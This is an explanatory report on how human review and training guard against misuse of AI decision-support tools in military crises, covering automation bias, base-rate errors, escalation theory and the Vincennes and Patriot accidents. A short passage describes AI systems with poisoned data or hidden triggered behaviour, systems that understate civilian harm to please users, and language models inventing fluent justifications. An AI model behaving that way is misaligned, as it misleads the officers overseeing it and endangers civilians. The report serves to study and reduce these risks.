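# Human oversight and personnel training as safeguards against misuse of AI in military decisions

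## Basic ideas: machine advice, human oversight and unintended escalation

Human oversight of military AI means that a person reviews what an AI system proposes or does and has the authority to refuse or stop it. Armed forces now use AI systems to find targets, summarise intelligence and propose courses of action, and they usually require a person to approve any action that follows. One reason is legal. *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains that humans remain responsible for decisions to use force. The other reason is practical, as the person should catch the machine's mistakes before anyone acts on them. In a crisis between armed states, a mistake that the person misses could widen a conflict that neither government wanted to widen.

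### From sensor data to a head of government

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and offers assessments or recommendations that a person may accept or reject. It may describe a situation (for instance, by flagging relevant reports), predict what will happen next, or recommend an action, such as striking a particular target. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, point out that such software has long existed and only its methods are new. Earlier versions followed rules that programmers wrote by hand. Recent ones learn patterns from data, and some contain large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The US military's Maven Smart System is a recent example.

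*AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes an imagined case in which a military headquarters uses an AI system to plan a strike. Intelligence analysts ask the system for targets in their area. It combines intercepted conversations between enemy commanders, satellite images of hidden vehicles and social media posts by civilians who have noticed military traffic. It then produces a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm to civilians nearby. A targeting analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it, and the system pairs available aircraft or launchers with suitable munitions. Then new intelligence shows the target preparing to move. The analyst asks for options that use only what is already in position, and the one munition within reach has a larger blast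 radius. A military lawyer and the authorising commander must weigh the chance that the target escapes against the added danger to civilians.

People can check different parts of the recommendation at several points along this path. The analyst is closest to the evidence and can open the satellite image to see whether the vehicles are there. The lawyer can question the estimate of civilian harm. The commander can ask whether the strike serves the operation, but will rarely have time to look at the image.

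In a grave crisis the decision goes up to a head of government, who may have a few minutes and a short briefing. By then several people have condensed the system's output, and they may have left out a low confidence level shown beside the original entry. A political leader can contribute a view of the whole conflict. Morgan (2012), in *Dancing with the Bear*, a study of escalation for the French institute Ifri, gives the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as a case of a political leader showing restraint. US military leaders pressed for an invasion of Cuba, or at least air strikes on the Soviet missiles there, and President Kennedy resisted them. Kennedy could do that without knowing whether any single photograph had been read correctly, but a leader who wants to act has little means of noticing that a photograph was misread.

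### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of oversight often use phrases about a "loop", the cycle from detecting a target to attacking it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a briefing paper for the US Congress, matches these phrases to the weapon categories in the US directive on autonomy in weapon systems.

- **Human in the loop:** the system cannot act until a person approves the action. The directive calls such weapons semi-autonomous.
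- **Human on the loop:** the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
- **Human out of the loop:** once someone has activated the weapon, it selects and engages targets with no further human intervention.

The same machine can switch between these arrangements. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the Patriot, a US air-defence missile system. In manual mode the operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected, and in "auto-fire" mode the system engages it without waiting for the operator. Whether there is a "human in the loop" therefore depends on the system's setting and the operator's orders, either of which can change during a war.

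A decision-support system does harm only if a person accepts a wrong output as true and acts on it, which is why Blanchard and Bruun locate the safeguard in the user's ability to challenge, correct or disregard the output. In principle, this is a stronger safeguard than supervising an autonomous weapon, because nothing happens until someone decides to act.

### How advice shapes a decision that a person makes

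The person makes the decision, but the system influences which options they consider. An analyst with a list of several hundred possible targets will study the top of it, so if the system has ranked a command post fortieth, nobody looks at it. A commander who receives three ways to attack a convoy may not see waiting or sending a warning listed as options. Designers also settle some questions months earlier, when they decide which features make an object count as a target. Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that the system has already framed the decision before the human enters it, and that users can hardly verify its recommendations independently when time is short.

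Human staffs also filter what a commander sees. No general has ever read all the raw intelligence, and every briefing leaves things out, so oversight cannot require an unfiltered view. But a commander can ask a staff officer why an option is missing and judge the answer partly by knowing the officer. This is harder with current AI. People often cannot reconstruct why a system ranked one item above another, and a language model asked for its reasons may make up a fluent justification. *AI for Military Decision-Making*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists this danger among the limits of these tools. A commander also has time to question each target when a staff produces ten a day, but not when a system produces hundreds, unless somebody deliberately slows it down.

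Armed forces buy AI advisory systems because sensors now collect more data than people can read. A good system may alert an analyst to a school beside an ammunition store. Problems arise when people rely on a system more or less than its quality justifies.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

The standard terms for that gap come from research on aircraft cockpits, control rooms and similar workplaces. In their 1997 paper *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished four things people do with automation.

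*Use* means an operator voluntarily switching automation on or off. Trust, workload and risk all influence the choice, which is hard to predict because individuals differ so much.

*Misuse* is overreliance, in which an operator stops monitoring a system properly or lets its output distort a decision. The term does not imply bad intent, and even a conscientious officer can misuse a system. In military settings, misuse also includes using a system for a task it was not designed or tested for. CSET warns that flexible software without well-defined uses encourages this, because it will answer almost any question, even one that no data can answer with certainty, such as "What will the enemy do?"

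*Disuse* means that the operator ignores the automation or turns it off. The common cause is false alarms, which often occur because the system's designers overlooked how rare the dangerous event is. As a hypothetical example, suppose a missile warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of checks when there is no attack. If an attack is under way in one check out of 10,000, then a million checks include 100 attacks, and the system catches 99 of them. The other 999,900 checks produce 9,999 false alarms. Only about one alarm in a hundred is real, so operators soon learn to doubt the system and are usually right to do so.

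*Abuse*, the last of the four, occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how people will perform afterwards, leaving the operator with whatever tasks the machine does not do. For example, a headquarters might install a targeting system, cut the number of analysts, and keep one of them to approve the results. Parasuraman and Riley noted that such abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. An operator's error may therefore originate in a procurement decision, in which case more care by the operator cannot correct its cause.

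A psychological cause of misuse is automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's output even against contrary evidence. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong machine advice. For example, an analyst approves a strike on a bus that the system has labelled a missile launcher, despite having a clear picture of the bus. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no prompt. For example, a watch officer waiting for an alert does not report a column of tanks crossing a border in plain view of a camera. Omissions are harder to find afterwards because they leave no order or approval to examine.

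The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, rejecting machine advice that is reliable enough to accept. It can kill people too, for example when an officer dismisses a correct warning that civilians have entered a building. The goal is therefore calibrated trust, which matches the system's reliability on the task at hand. Calibration is difficult mainly because that reliability depends on the circumstances. If an attack is under way in one of every hundred checks during a severe crisis, a million checks by the missile-warning system described earlier will produce 9,900 correct alarms and 9,900 false ones. An alarm that was almost certainly false in peacetime is now as likely true as not, even though the software is the same. Nobody in a real crisis knows whether the right figure is one in a hundred or one in a million, so even a perfectly rational officer would have to guess how far to trust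 the system.

### Deliberate, accidental and inadvertent escalation

Morgan and four colleagues had earlier defined escalation in *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a monograph from the US research organisation RAND, as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold that at least one participant considers significant. Thresholds are often invisible from outside. As Morgan later put it, they exist purely in the minds of the parties, and a threshold that matters to one side may not matter to the other.

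Deliberate escalation happens when a state knowingly crosses such a line because it expects to gain. Germany did so in the First World War when it began unrestricted submarine warfare, hoping to cripple the British war economy. The usual counter is deterrence, which means persuading the other side that escalating will leave it worse off.

Accidental escalation follows from an event that nobody in command intended. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, and that raid contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz, its bombing campaign against British cities. Threats cannot deter accidents, but reliable equipment and clear procedures can make them less likely.

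In inadvertent escalation, a conflict grows because one side's deliberate act crosses a line that it did not know mattered to the other. The concept owes most to the political scientist Barry Posen, whose *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992) studied the military competition in Europe during the 1980s and argued that pressure to use nuclear weapons could arise naturally during conventional fighting. In a conventional war, NATO would have wanted to suppress Soviet air-defence radars to protect its aircraft, and to attack Soviet submarines in the Arctic, some of which carried nuclear missiles. Each operation made military sense, but Soviet leaders would have seen the two together as blinding their warning system and reducing the forces they needed to answer a nuclear attack. They might then have used nuclear weapons while they still could.

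A smaller but real case occurred during NATO's 1995 air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army. Serbian air defences in north-west Bosnia were dense, so planners sent Tomahawk cruise missiles ahead of the strike aircraft. They chose the missiles because they were available and suited the job, but Morgan recounts that Serbian leaders saw their use as a major escalation.

*Wars Are Not Accidents*, from the MIT Center for International Studies, finds that few wars in history have been truly inadvertent, in the sense of breaking out without policymakers' authorisation. This is a reason to doubt talk of states stumbling into war, but it weakens Posen's argument less than it may seem to. Posen writes about a war already under way, in which leaders on both sides authorise every step without knowing how the other side will interpret it.

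Unintended escalation can be accidental or inadvertent, and machine advice can contribute to each in a different way. A system that mistakes a civilian aircraft for a bomber can cause an accident if a person commits the error of commission and fires. Inadvertent escalation can happen without a technical error. For example, the top entry on a target list might be a correctly labelled air-defence radar, with a well-calibrated confidence level and a low estimate of civilian harm. But the radar might also feed the enemy's nuclear warning network, or the enemy's leaders might regard the province around it as off limits. An analyst who checks the entry against the satellite image will correctly pass it. To catch the danger, someone has to ask what the strike would mean to the other government, and the data may contain nothing on that.

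### The two safeguards

Armed forces rely mainly on two protections. One is required human judgment, a rule that a person must decide, or at least be able to intervene, before a system's output leads to the use of force. The US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since 2025, calls its standard "appropriate levels of human judgment". Such a rule is meant to prevent attacks based on false identifications and to give someone with political sense the chance to stop a strike that is accurate but unwise.

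Training and doctrine are the other protection against misuse. Doctrine is official guidance on how a force fights, including when it may use a system and who decides. Training should teach operators and commanders where a system fails, so that their trust better matches its reliability, and doctrine should keep the system away from tasks for which it has not been tested. Both are also meant to make the required human judgment better informed, because an officer who does not know how a system fails has little basis for refusing its advice. Training, in turn, depends on oversight that gives officers the time and freedom to refuse. An officer who knows the system's faults may still approve a strike if there are only forty seconds to decide and a superior expects a yes.

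## Theory: why people may misuse machine advice in a crisis

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows a machine's cue without consulting contrary evidence within easy reach. In the strong form, the person knows of that evidence and follows the cue anyway. More time would help an officer who approved a wrong recommendation without a chance to check the evidence against it, but would do little for one who checked and still trusted the machine more.

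Most of the theory comes from research on cockpits, chemical plants and hospitals. Serious crises between armed states are rare, so applying the theory to them is largely inference, and some proposed causes of misuse carry over better than others.

### Too little time and too much to check

Checking machine advice takes effort, which people try to limit. An analyst with a machine summary of forty reports can accept the summary or read the reports. Ten minutes before a briefing, the analyst has time only for the summary, which then replaces the search for information it was supposed to assist.

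Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed the evidence and found that people over-rely on machine advice even when doing a single task, typically in diagnosis, where advice is hard to verify. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, had mostly attributed over-reliance to juggling several tasks at once. The review linked it to the mental load of the decision. An analyst can verify in seconds that a photograph shows a truck, but may need dozens of reports to verify that an enemy division is preparing to attack. This explanation therefore implies that people will over-rely most on the judgments that matter most in a crisis.

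Overload cannot fully explain why people follow wrong advice. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), 120 medical students prescribed drugs with a simulated system whose alerts were sometimes wrong. Some cases contained six pieces of information and others seventeen, and the software interrupted the students during some of the simpler ones. Neither complexity nor interruption made a significant difference to how often wrong advice misled them. The experiment did not vary deadlines, so it did not test the effect of time pressure. But people evidently over-rely on advice even when they are not overloaded, so slowing a crisis down would not remove the problem by itself.

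### Output that looks more certain than it is

A staff officer who is guessing usually sounds unsure, but a language model may word a guess and a well-sourced finding in the same tone. The justifications these models invent also tend to match what the user already expects, and CSET cites research in which such explanations made people more willing to accept wrong recommendations. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* describes the same danger among surgeons and explains that people put less effort into forming another interpretation when they already have a fluent one. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, describes how people who do look further anchor on the machine's recommendation before gathering information for or against it, which tends to confirm what they have just read.

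Precise numbers can mislead in a similar way. An officer who knows that a warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks may assume that an alarm is 99 per cent likely to be real. As in the earlier missile-warning example, the true figure depends on how rare attacks are, and even a much lower false-alarm rate does not change that. Take an invented system that also detects 99 per cent of attacks but gives a false alarm in only 1 check in 1,000. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that an alarm is real:

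P(attack, given an alarm) = true alarms ÷ (true alarms + false alarms)

Suppose an attack is under way in 1 check in 100,000. True alarms then occur in 0.99 × 0.00001 of checks, and false alarms in 0.001 × 0.99999. The share of alarms that are true is 0.0000099 ÷ 0.00100989, or about 1 per cent. If an attack is under way in 1 check in 1,000, that share is 0.00099 ÷ 0.001989, or about 50 per cent.

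In both cases the alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 990, which is 0.99 divided by 0.001. Only the odds before the alarm differ. They depend largely on what the other government intends, and testing the software cannot establish them. A Soviet duty officer had to judge those odds in 1983, when a warning system reported missiles that did not exist.

A second sensor of the same quality that failed independently of the first would raise the 1 per cent to about 91 per cent, but a second screen fed by the same sensor would not change it. In a headquarters where one system supplies many displays, officers can easily mistake the same information on several screens for independent confirmation.

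### Unclear scope and questions without good data

Systems that learn from data tend to fail when conditions differ from those in the data. CSET gives the example of models that predicted shopping and traffic well until the 2020 pandemic changed people's habits. In a military crisis, units disperse, radios go silent and civilians leave their homes, so a system trained on peacetime patterns may be least reliable when leaders consult it most.

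Misuse is harder to notice when a system has no clear scope. Companies have demonstrated products meant to identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, draft plans and send commands to a remotely piloted vehicle. CSET expects users of such a product to unknowingly apply it to tasks for which nobody has validated it. A system can also come to be used higher up the chain of command. A trained intelligence officer may spot what a machine summary has missed, but a senior commander using the same tool may lack the background to do so.

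More data cannot answer some questions, just as thousands of tosses can show that a coin is fair but not how it will land next. An enemy leader may not yet have decided whether to attack, in which case no sensor can find the answer. There are also few past cases to learn from. CSET puts the number of uprisings available for training a predictive model at hundreds at most, and crises between nuclear powers are far rarer. Adversaries also hide and deceive. A model can still produce a percentage despite these problems. Officers who have rightly learned to trust a system's forecast of where a missile will land, which rests on physics, may also trust its forecast of whether the enemy will launch one.

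Past performance is an even worse guide if someone has tampered with the system. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that an attacker could corrupt the training data, feed in false sensor readings, or plant a hidden behaviour that appears only under a chosen condition. Months of good results would not show how a system with such a hidden behaviour would act during an attack.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways also describe faults that arise without enemy interference. Developers may unintentionally reward a system for finding targets that are easy to confirm rather than targets that matter. A system rewarded for following doctrine may do badly against an opponent who uses irregular tactics. A system may also understate civilian harm because its users want to hear a low figure, or favour escalation because it weighs tactical gains and neglects political damage. Researchers have observed such faults in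 experiments with advanced models, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways claim only that these could plausibly affect military operations.

Another CSET report describes a dilemma for leaders, who use AI to reduce uncertainty but then become uncertain whether the AI works. Bad information from a faulty system could cause inadvertent escalation. Leaders who discover that an enemy has compromised a system could also escalate deliberately, if they expect war and doubt that their critical forces would still function.

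### What monitoring does to skill and attention

Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist who studied industrial plants, wrote the classic account of how automation changes the person who supervises it. In *Ironies of Automation*, she observed that operators usually still have to take over when something goes wrong, which is when the work is hardest.

By the time operators have to take over from an automated system, they are out of practice. Skills fade without use, and people recall knowledge more easily when they use it often. Operators also need a feel for the current situation. Bainbridge noted that those in manually controlled plants might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get it, but a person summoned by an alarm does not have that time. Supervisors of early automated plants had the necessary skills because they had once run the process by hand. Later generations could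 not be expected to have them, and armed forces may face the same problem once the analysts who learned to read raw intelligence retire.

People's attention fails sooner than their skill. Even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making them write a log does not solve this, because they can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. The finding applies well to a missile-warning centre but less well to a busy targeting cell, where an analyst sees a constant stream of items and is more likely to suffer from repetition than from a lack of events.

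Bainbridge's most serious objection applies to both. Management installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than people do, and then asks a person to check those decisions. If the decisions depend on more factors than a person can weigh in the time available, the person can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The objection is weaker for advice that a person can compare with separate evidence, such as a photograph, and strongest for a ranking of several hundred targets.

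Endsley argues that AI makes supervision even harder because a system that continues to learn can change without its users noticing, so their idea of where it fails goes out of date. People are also poor judges of their own awareness. In one survey of Tesla drivers that Endsley cites, 46 per cent believed the autopilot improved their awareness of what was happening, while 45 per cent reported becoming more complacent.

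### How better accuracy can mean more uncaught errors

Endsley calls the central difficulty the "automation conundrum": the more reliable the automation, the less likely its supervisors are to know what they need to know when they must step in. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes the same pattern in medicine, where clinicians are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, they are doing several things at once and their shift is ending. Most checks of a reliable system find nothing, so each further check seems a waste of time. People are more tempted to skip the check when the advice is also hard to verify, as in the diagnostic tasks that Lyell and Coiera reviewed.

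In a hypothetical case, a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the errors misses 10, while one who catches 20 per cent misses 40.

Now suppose the system replaced an older one that made 100 errors in 1,000. Reviewers knew the old system was poor, so they stayed alert, caught 80 of the errors and missed 20. The new system makes only 50 errors in 1,000, but if its good reputation lowers the catch rate to 20 per cent, reviewers miss 40, twice as many as before.

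This can happen only within limits. Reviewers who miss a fifth of all errors can at worst start missing all of them, which is five times as many. A system that made fewer than 20 errors in 1,000 would therefore let through fewer errors than the old arrangement even if nobody checked it. Error counts also leave out severity, and one error in a nuclear crisis may do more harm than ten on an ordinary day. Endsley cites what the psychologist Chris Wickens calls the "lumberjack effect", in which automation improves routine results but makes failures in unusual situations more catastrophic.

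Careful reviewers can also reject sound advice. Suppose the alert reviewer of the new system refuses a tenth of its 950 sound recommendations. That makes 95 mistaken refusals and 40 correct ones, so about 70 per cent of the refusals are wrong. A commander who saw only that figure might tell the reviewer to stop interfering, although the reviewer is preventing four errors in five.

### Agreement among leaders and shared responsibility

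Groupthink is the tendency of a close group to suppress doubts for the sake of agreement. It happens without AI, and the British defence ministry wrote a handbook partly to guard against it after the official inquiry into the 2003 Iraq war. Machine advice could make it worse by giving everyone the same starting point. If a defence minister, a chief of staff and an intelligence director have all read one system's summary, their agreement is worth little more than a single opinion. A dissenter must then argue against both colleagues and the system's estimate. A model that tends to produce answers its user will like may also present a leader's own suspicion as analysis. These risks are inferred from known tendencies, and a model instructed to argue the opposite case might have the reverse effect.

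When several people share responsibility for checking, each can leave it to the others. The analyst expects the lawyer to object to any mistake, the lawyer assumes that the analyst has looked at the image, and the commander relies on both. In the example above, one careful reviewer misses 10 of the 50 errors. Three reviewers who each catch only 20 per cent, because each counts on the others, would together miss about 26, even if they worked independently. A review of clinical studies (abstract reprinted in Ethical Psychology, 2026) lists emphasis on the user's accountability among the things that reduce automation bias, which is consistent with diffused responsibility being part of the cause.

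### Fear of delay, and procedures that build over-reliance in

Armed forces worry that slower decisions will lose a war. CSET quotes an Australian statement that adversaries who adopt AI are expected to greatly shorten their decision cycle. US admiral Brad Cooper wrote in March 2026 that AI tools could do in seconds work that once took hours or even days. If each side expects the other to speed up, neither wants to be the only one that stops to check the machine's advice, though both might be safer if both did.

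The fear of acting too late is better founded for some decisions than for others. A ship's crew has seconds to stop an incoming missile, and hesitation can be fatal. A government deciding whether to retaliate for a border incident can often wait, particularly if its forces would survive a first strike. Treating every decision like missile defence creates unnecessary time pressure.

That pressure reaches the officer as an order, a quota or a staffing plan. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) report in *Beyond Targeting* that a US Army corps using Maven did targeting work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 in 2003. This saves staff but leaves far fewer people to notice a mistake. An analyst who received 480 recommendations in an eight-hour shift and needed five minutes to check each one properly could check only 96, a fifth of the total. If those 96 were chosen at random, even perfect checking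 would catch only about 20 per cent of the errors, the same share as the inattentive reviewer caught in the earlier example.

This analyst's judgment is sound. Jovchevski and colleagues hold that errors forced by an unreasonable workload are not automation bias, and they would count some of them as wrongful use of the system. One test is to imagine a rested, skilled replacement working under the same orders. If the replacement would make the same mistakes, the orders are the cause. The distinction is not always clear, since loss of skill appears in the individual but may result from years of staffing decisions. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* likewise finds that an organisation's policies can embed automation bias.

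Kahn (2025) warns in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that merely placing a person in front of a machine gives a false sense of security. More human control is not always safer, and Kahn gives the example of US Navy pilots, who keep their hands off the stick when a catapult launches their F/A-18 from a carrier because manual corrections make a crash more likely. Requiring pilots to defer to the machine is sensible because the task is narrow and governed by physics. Those reasons would not justify an order to accept a machine's assessment of enemy intent.

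### The argument that machine advice can calm a crisis

People also make terrible mistakes without AI. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the US air strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. Software does not need sleep, and it can find patterns that an exhausted staff would miss. The scholars Holmes and Wheeler argue that AI could also correct leaders' misperceptions and help them understand an adversary's fears.

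Machine advice could plausibly help in a crisis. A system might show that troop movements which alarm a government match an exercise held every autumn. It might flag that a radar on the target list also serves the enemy's nuclear warning network, the danger that Posen described. It might also cut a long briefing to a few pages, reducing the overload that contributes to misuse.

But the hopeful case assumes that the system has relevant information about how the adversary sees things. It may have this for exercises and radars, but data on a leader's private fears are as poor as data on intent. Leaders would also have to heed advice they dislike, and people accept advice more readily when it fits what they already believe. Reassurance can also be wrong, and a government that dismissed a real attack because its software reported an exercise would have made an error of omission.

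Pessimists about machine advice assume, often without saying so, that staff would judge better without it. The proper comparison is with the same tired staff in the same crisis, reading the same flood of reports on their own. If they would have mistaken a military exercise for an invasion, a system that is wrong one time in ten may still be an improvement. The system compares best with unaided staff on factual questions that someone can verify, and worst on questions about intent.

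Much also depends on how leaders use the time they save. Suppose a system cuts a briefing from twenty minutes to five, and a head of government has thirty minutes to decide. That leaves twenty-five minutes for questions, a call to the other government or a second look at the evidence. If the staff brings the deadline forward by fifteen minutes because the briefing is shorter, the head of government has the same ten minutes as before.

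## Accident records: the Vincennes, the Patriot and the 1983 Soviet false alarm

Air-defence crews relied on computers to track and classify targets decades before today's AI systems, often with only minutes to decide whether to fire. Researchers can use their accidents to check whether the causes of misuse that theory predicts occur in real operations. When a ship or battery records its data, investigators can also compare what a machine displayed with what its operators remember.

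### The Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, a US Navy cruiser, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The crew believed the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructed the flight from testimony and from the tapes of Aegis, the ship's combat system, which links radar, computers, displays and missiles. When the airliner took off, the Vincennes had been firing at Iranian gunboats for about four minutes. The timeline below gives the events that followed in Iranian local time.

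- **10:17:** The airliner left Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used, 27 minutes late. Aegis detected it 47 nautical miles away, and an operator labelled it "unknown-assumed enemy".
- **10:20:** The identification supervisor reported a transponder code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. The ship was already sending radio warnings, and the aircraft did not answer.
- **10:21:** The Vincennes told the regional commander that it would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. The commander agreed but said to warn it first. An officer called out that it might be a commercial flight, and Captain Will Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement.
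- **10:22:** The aircraft reached 20 miles and Rogers held fire.
- **10:23:** Another operator began reporting that the aircraft was descending. It was in fact climbing past 11,000 feet. Rogers decided to fire.
- **10:24:** Two missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet.

The report of an F-14 began with a real signal. The tapes contain only one code from the airliner, in a mode that both civilian and military aircraft can use. The F-14 code appeared on a separate indicator whose listening zone an operator had to move by hand. The supervisor left it over the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Investigators thought the indicator had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground, because the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far.

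Aegis measured the altitude correctly throughout, but the large screens in front of the captain could not show it, and it appeared only as a number on individual consoles. Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats and relied on an air-defence adviser seated beside him. The adviser passed on the reports of a descent without looking at the altitude on his own console. He testified that he knew the people reporting and had no reason to doubt them.

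The Navy's records support CSET's statement that Aegis identified the aircraft as ascending, but not its statement that Aegis identified it as civilian. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his review that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. The crew trusted one indicator too much and failed to read another, but they did not overrule a machine that had labelled the aircraft an airliner, so the case does not fit neatly under either automation bias or algorithm aversion.

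Investigators never established why several people believed that the aircraft was descending. Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced of one story unconsciously distorts the data to fit it. Fogarty also thought that the operator might have confused altitude with range, which really was falling. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software in military accidents, gives a third explanation. Aegis changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131, and 4474 passed to a US aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who then checked 4474 would have received the altitude of a descending plane. Fogarty ruled out a track mix-up on the data link between ships, yet his timeline records an operator calling up 4474 for five seconds when it belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away. The right remedy depends on the explanation, since stress training would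 not help an operator who had correctly read the altitude of the wrong aircraft.

Fogarty found no negligence on board. He cited stress and lack of time, and said Iran shared responsibility because it had let an airliner fly near a battle. The head of US Central Command censured the air-defence adviser for failing to check the reports, but Crowe objected and the Secretary of Defense had the censure withdrawn.

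The two admirals disagreed about whether knowing the correct altitude would have saved the airliner. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone. Crowe doubted that the altitude would have changed the decision, because an aircraft from a military airfield was still approaching and ignoring warnings. Evidence from the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, partly supports both views. Its captain noted an altitude of 11,000 feet and judged the aircraft harmless, but the Sides was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not heading for it.

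Crowe's public explanation also suggests that a person with full authority to refuse may still fire if the rules treat unresolved doubt as a threat. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Crowe said that Rogers never received clear evidence that the aircraft had not come to join the fight. Rogers was therefore looking for proof that the aircraft was harmless, which is hard to get in four minutes when the pilot is not listening.

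*Machine Failing* traces part of the accident to the 1970s, when Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, argued for a display showing how fast a target was climbing or descending. He lost, so operators had to compare successive altitudes in their heads or on paper during combat. The 153-page official report never mentions RCA, but Crowe recommended that the Navy consider showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens.

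The mistake also persisted after the engagement. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Crowe first publicly described the aircraft as diving at 7,000 to 9,000 feet outside its normal air corridor, while Fogarty found that it was climbing inside the corridor. Analysts needed several days to receive and process the tapes. In a faster crisis, both governments might have chosen their next step while Washington still believed the first account.

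### The Patriot batteries, 2003

The US Army's Patriot system shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. The system can fire with an operator's approval or, in automatic mode, without it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), a psychologist who worked with the system for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked much lower, among aircraft that were easy to misidentify, and the Army initially instructed crews not to use automatic mode.

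That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which Patriot fired at Iraqi Scud missiles that arrived too fast for people to manage each step. The Army left the war confident in automatic operation, then used less experienced crews and trained them less. Hawley warned against this in an unpublished paper in 1992. *Machine Failing* recounts that during the war, a Patriot at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia missed a Scud that killed 28 US soldiers, because the Patriot's software lost precision when it ran for long periods. Specialists knew of the fault but had not expected crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

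At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that a nearby Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic identification query and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired in self-defence and killed both airmen.

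The software had followed its rules, but those rules were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the descending Tornado matched them. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure, that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew knew little about other air traffic. They could approve or refuse the shot, but they had almost no information beyond what the system already had.

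The crew had a little time, and the British board of inquiry thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited, because its flight path was changing. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training focused on recognising generic threats and included little on threats specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms.

Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it. Nobody was hurt. *Machine Failing* reports that pilots already feared flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often.

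After the loss of the Tornado, commanders asked for a second look before any shot. Batteries kept their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires at once. The interceptor searched for the missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and destroyed it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, which Hawley considered unfair because the crews in both shootdowns had followed their training.

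The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's record in the war. It called the missile defence a substantial success because crews had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. But it found that the main electronic identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in training exercises, and that batteries had received too little information from other air-defence systems. The board judged that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not skies full of friendly aircraft, and it asked for more operator control.

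As in the earlier missile-warning example, a low error rate gives little reassurance when real attacks are rare. By the board's figures, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the two shootdowns amount to one in roughly 20,000 flights. But Patriot crews engaged only nine real missiles, so 2 of their 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, destroyed a friendly aircraft.

### How the Army and Navy divided control

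CSET compares Patriot and Aegis because both can identify targets automatically and both have a setting in which they fire without human action. However, the Army and the Navy differed in how they prepared people to use these systems.

| | Army, Patriot | Navy, Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| **Control** | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Sailors can identify targets by hand even in an automatic setting |
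| **Training** | Repeated drills that encouraged trust in the system | A manual warning that identification equipment may malfunction |
| **Error in the accidents** | Crews acted on false targets | The crew missed a correct altitude |

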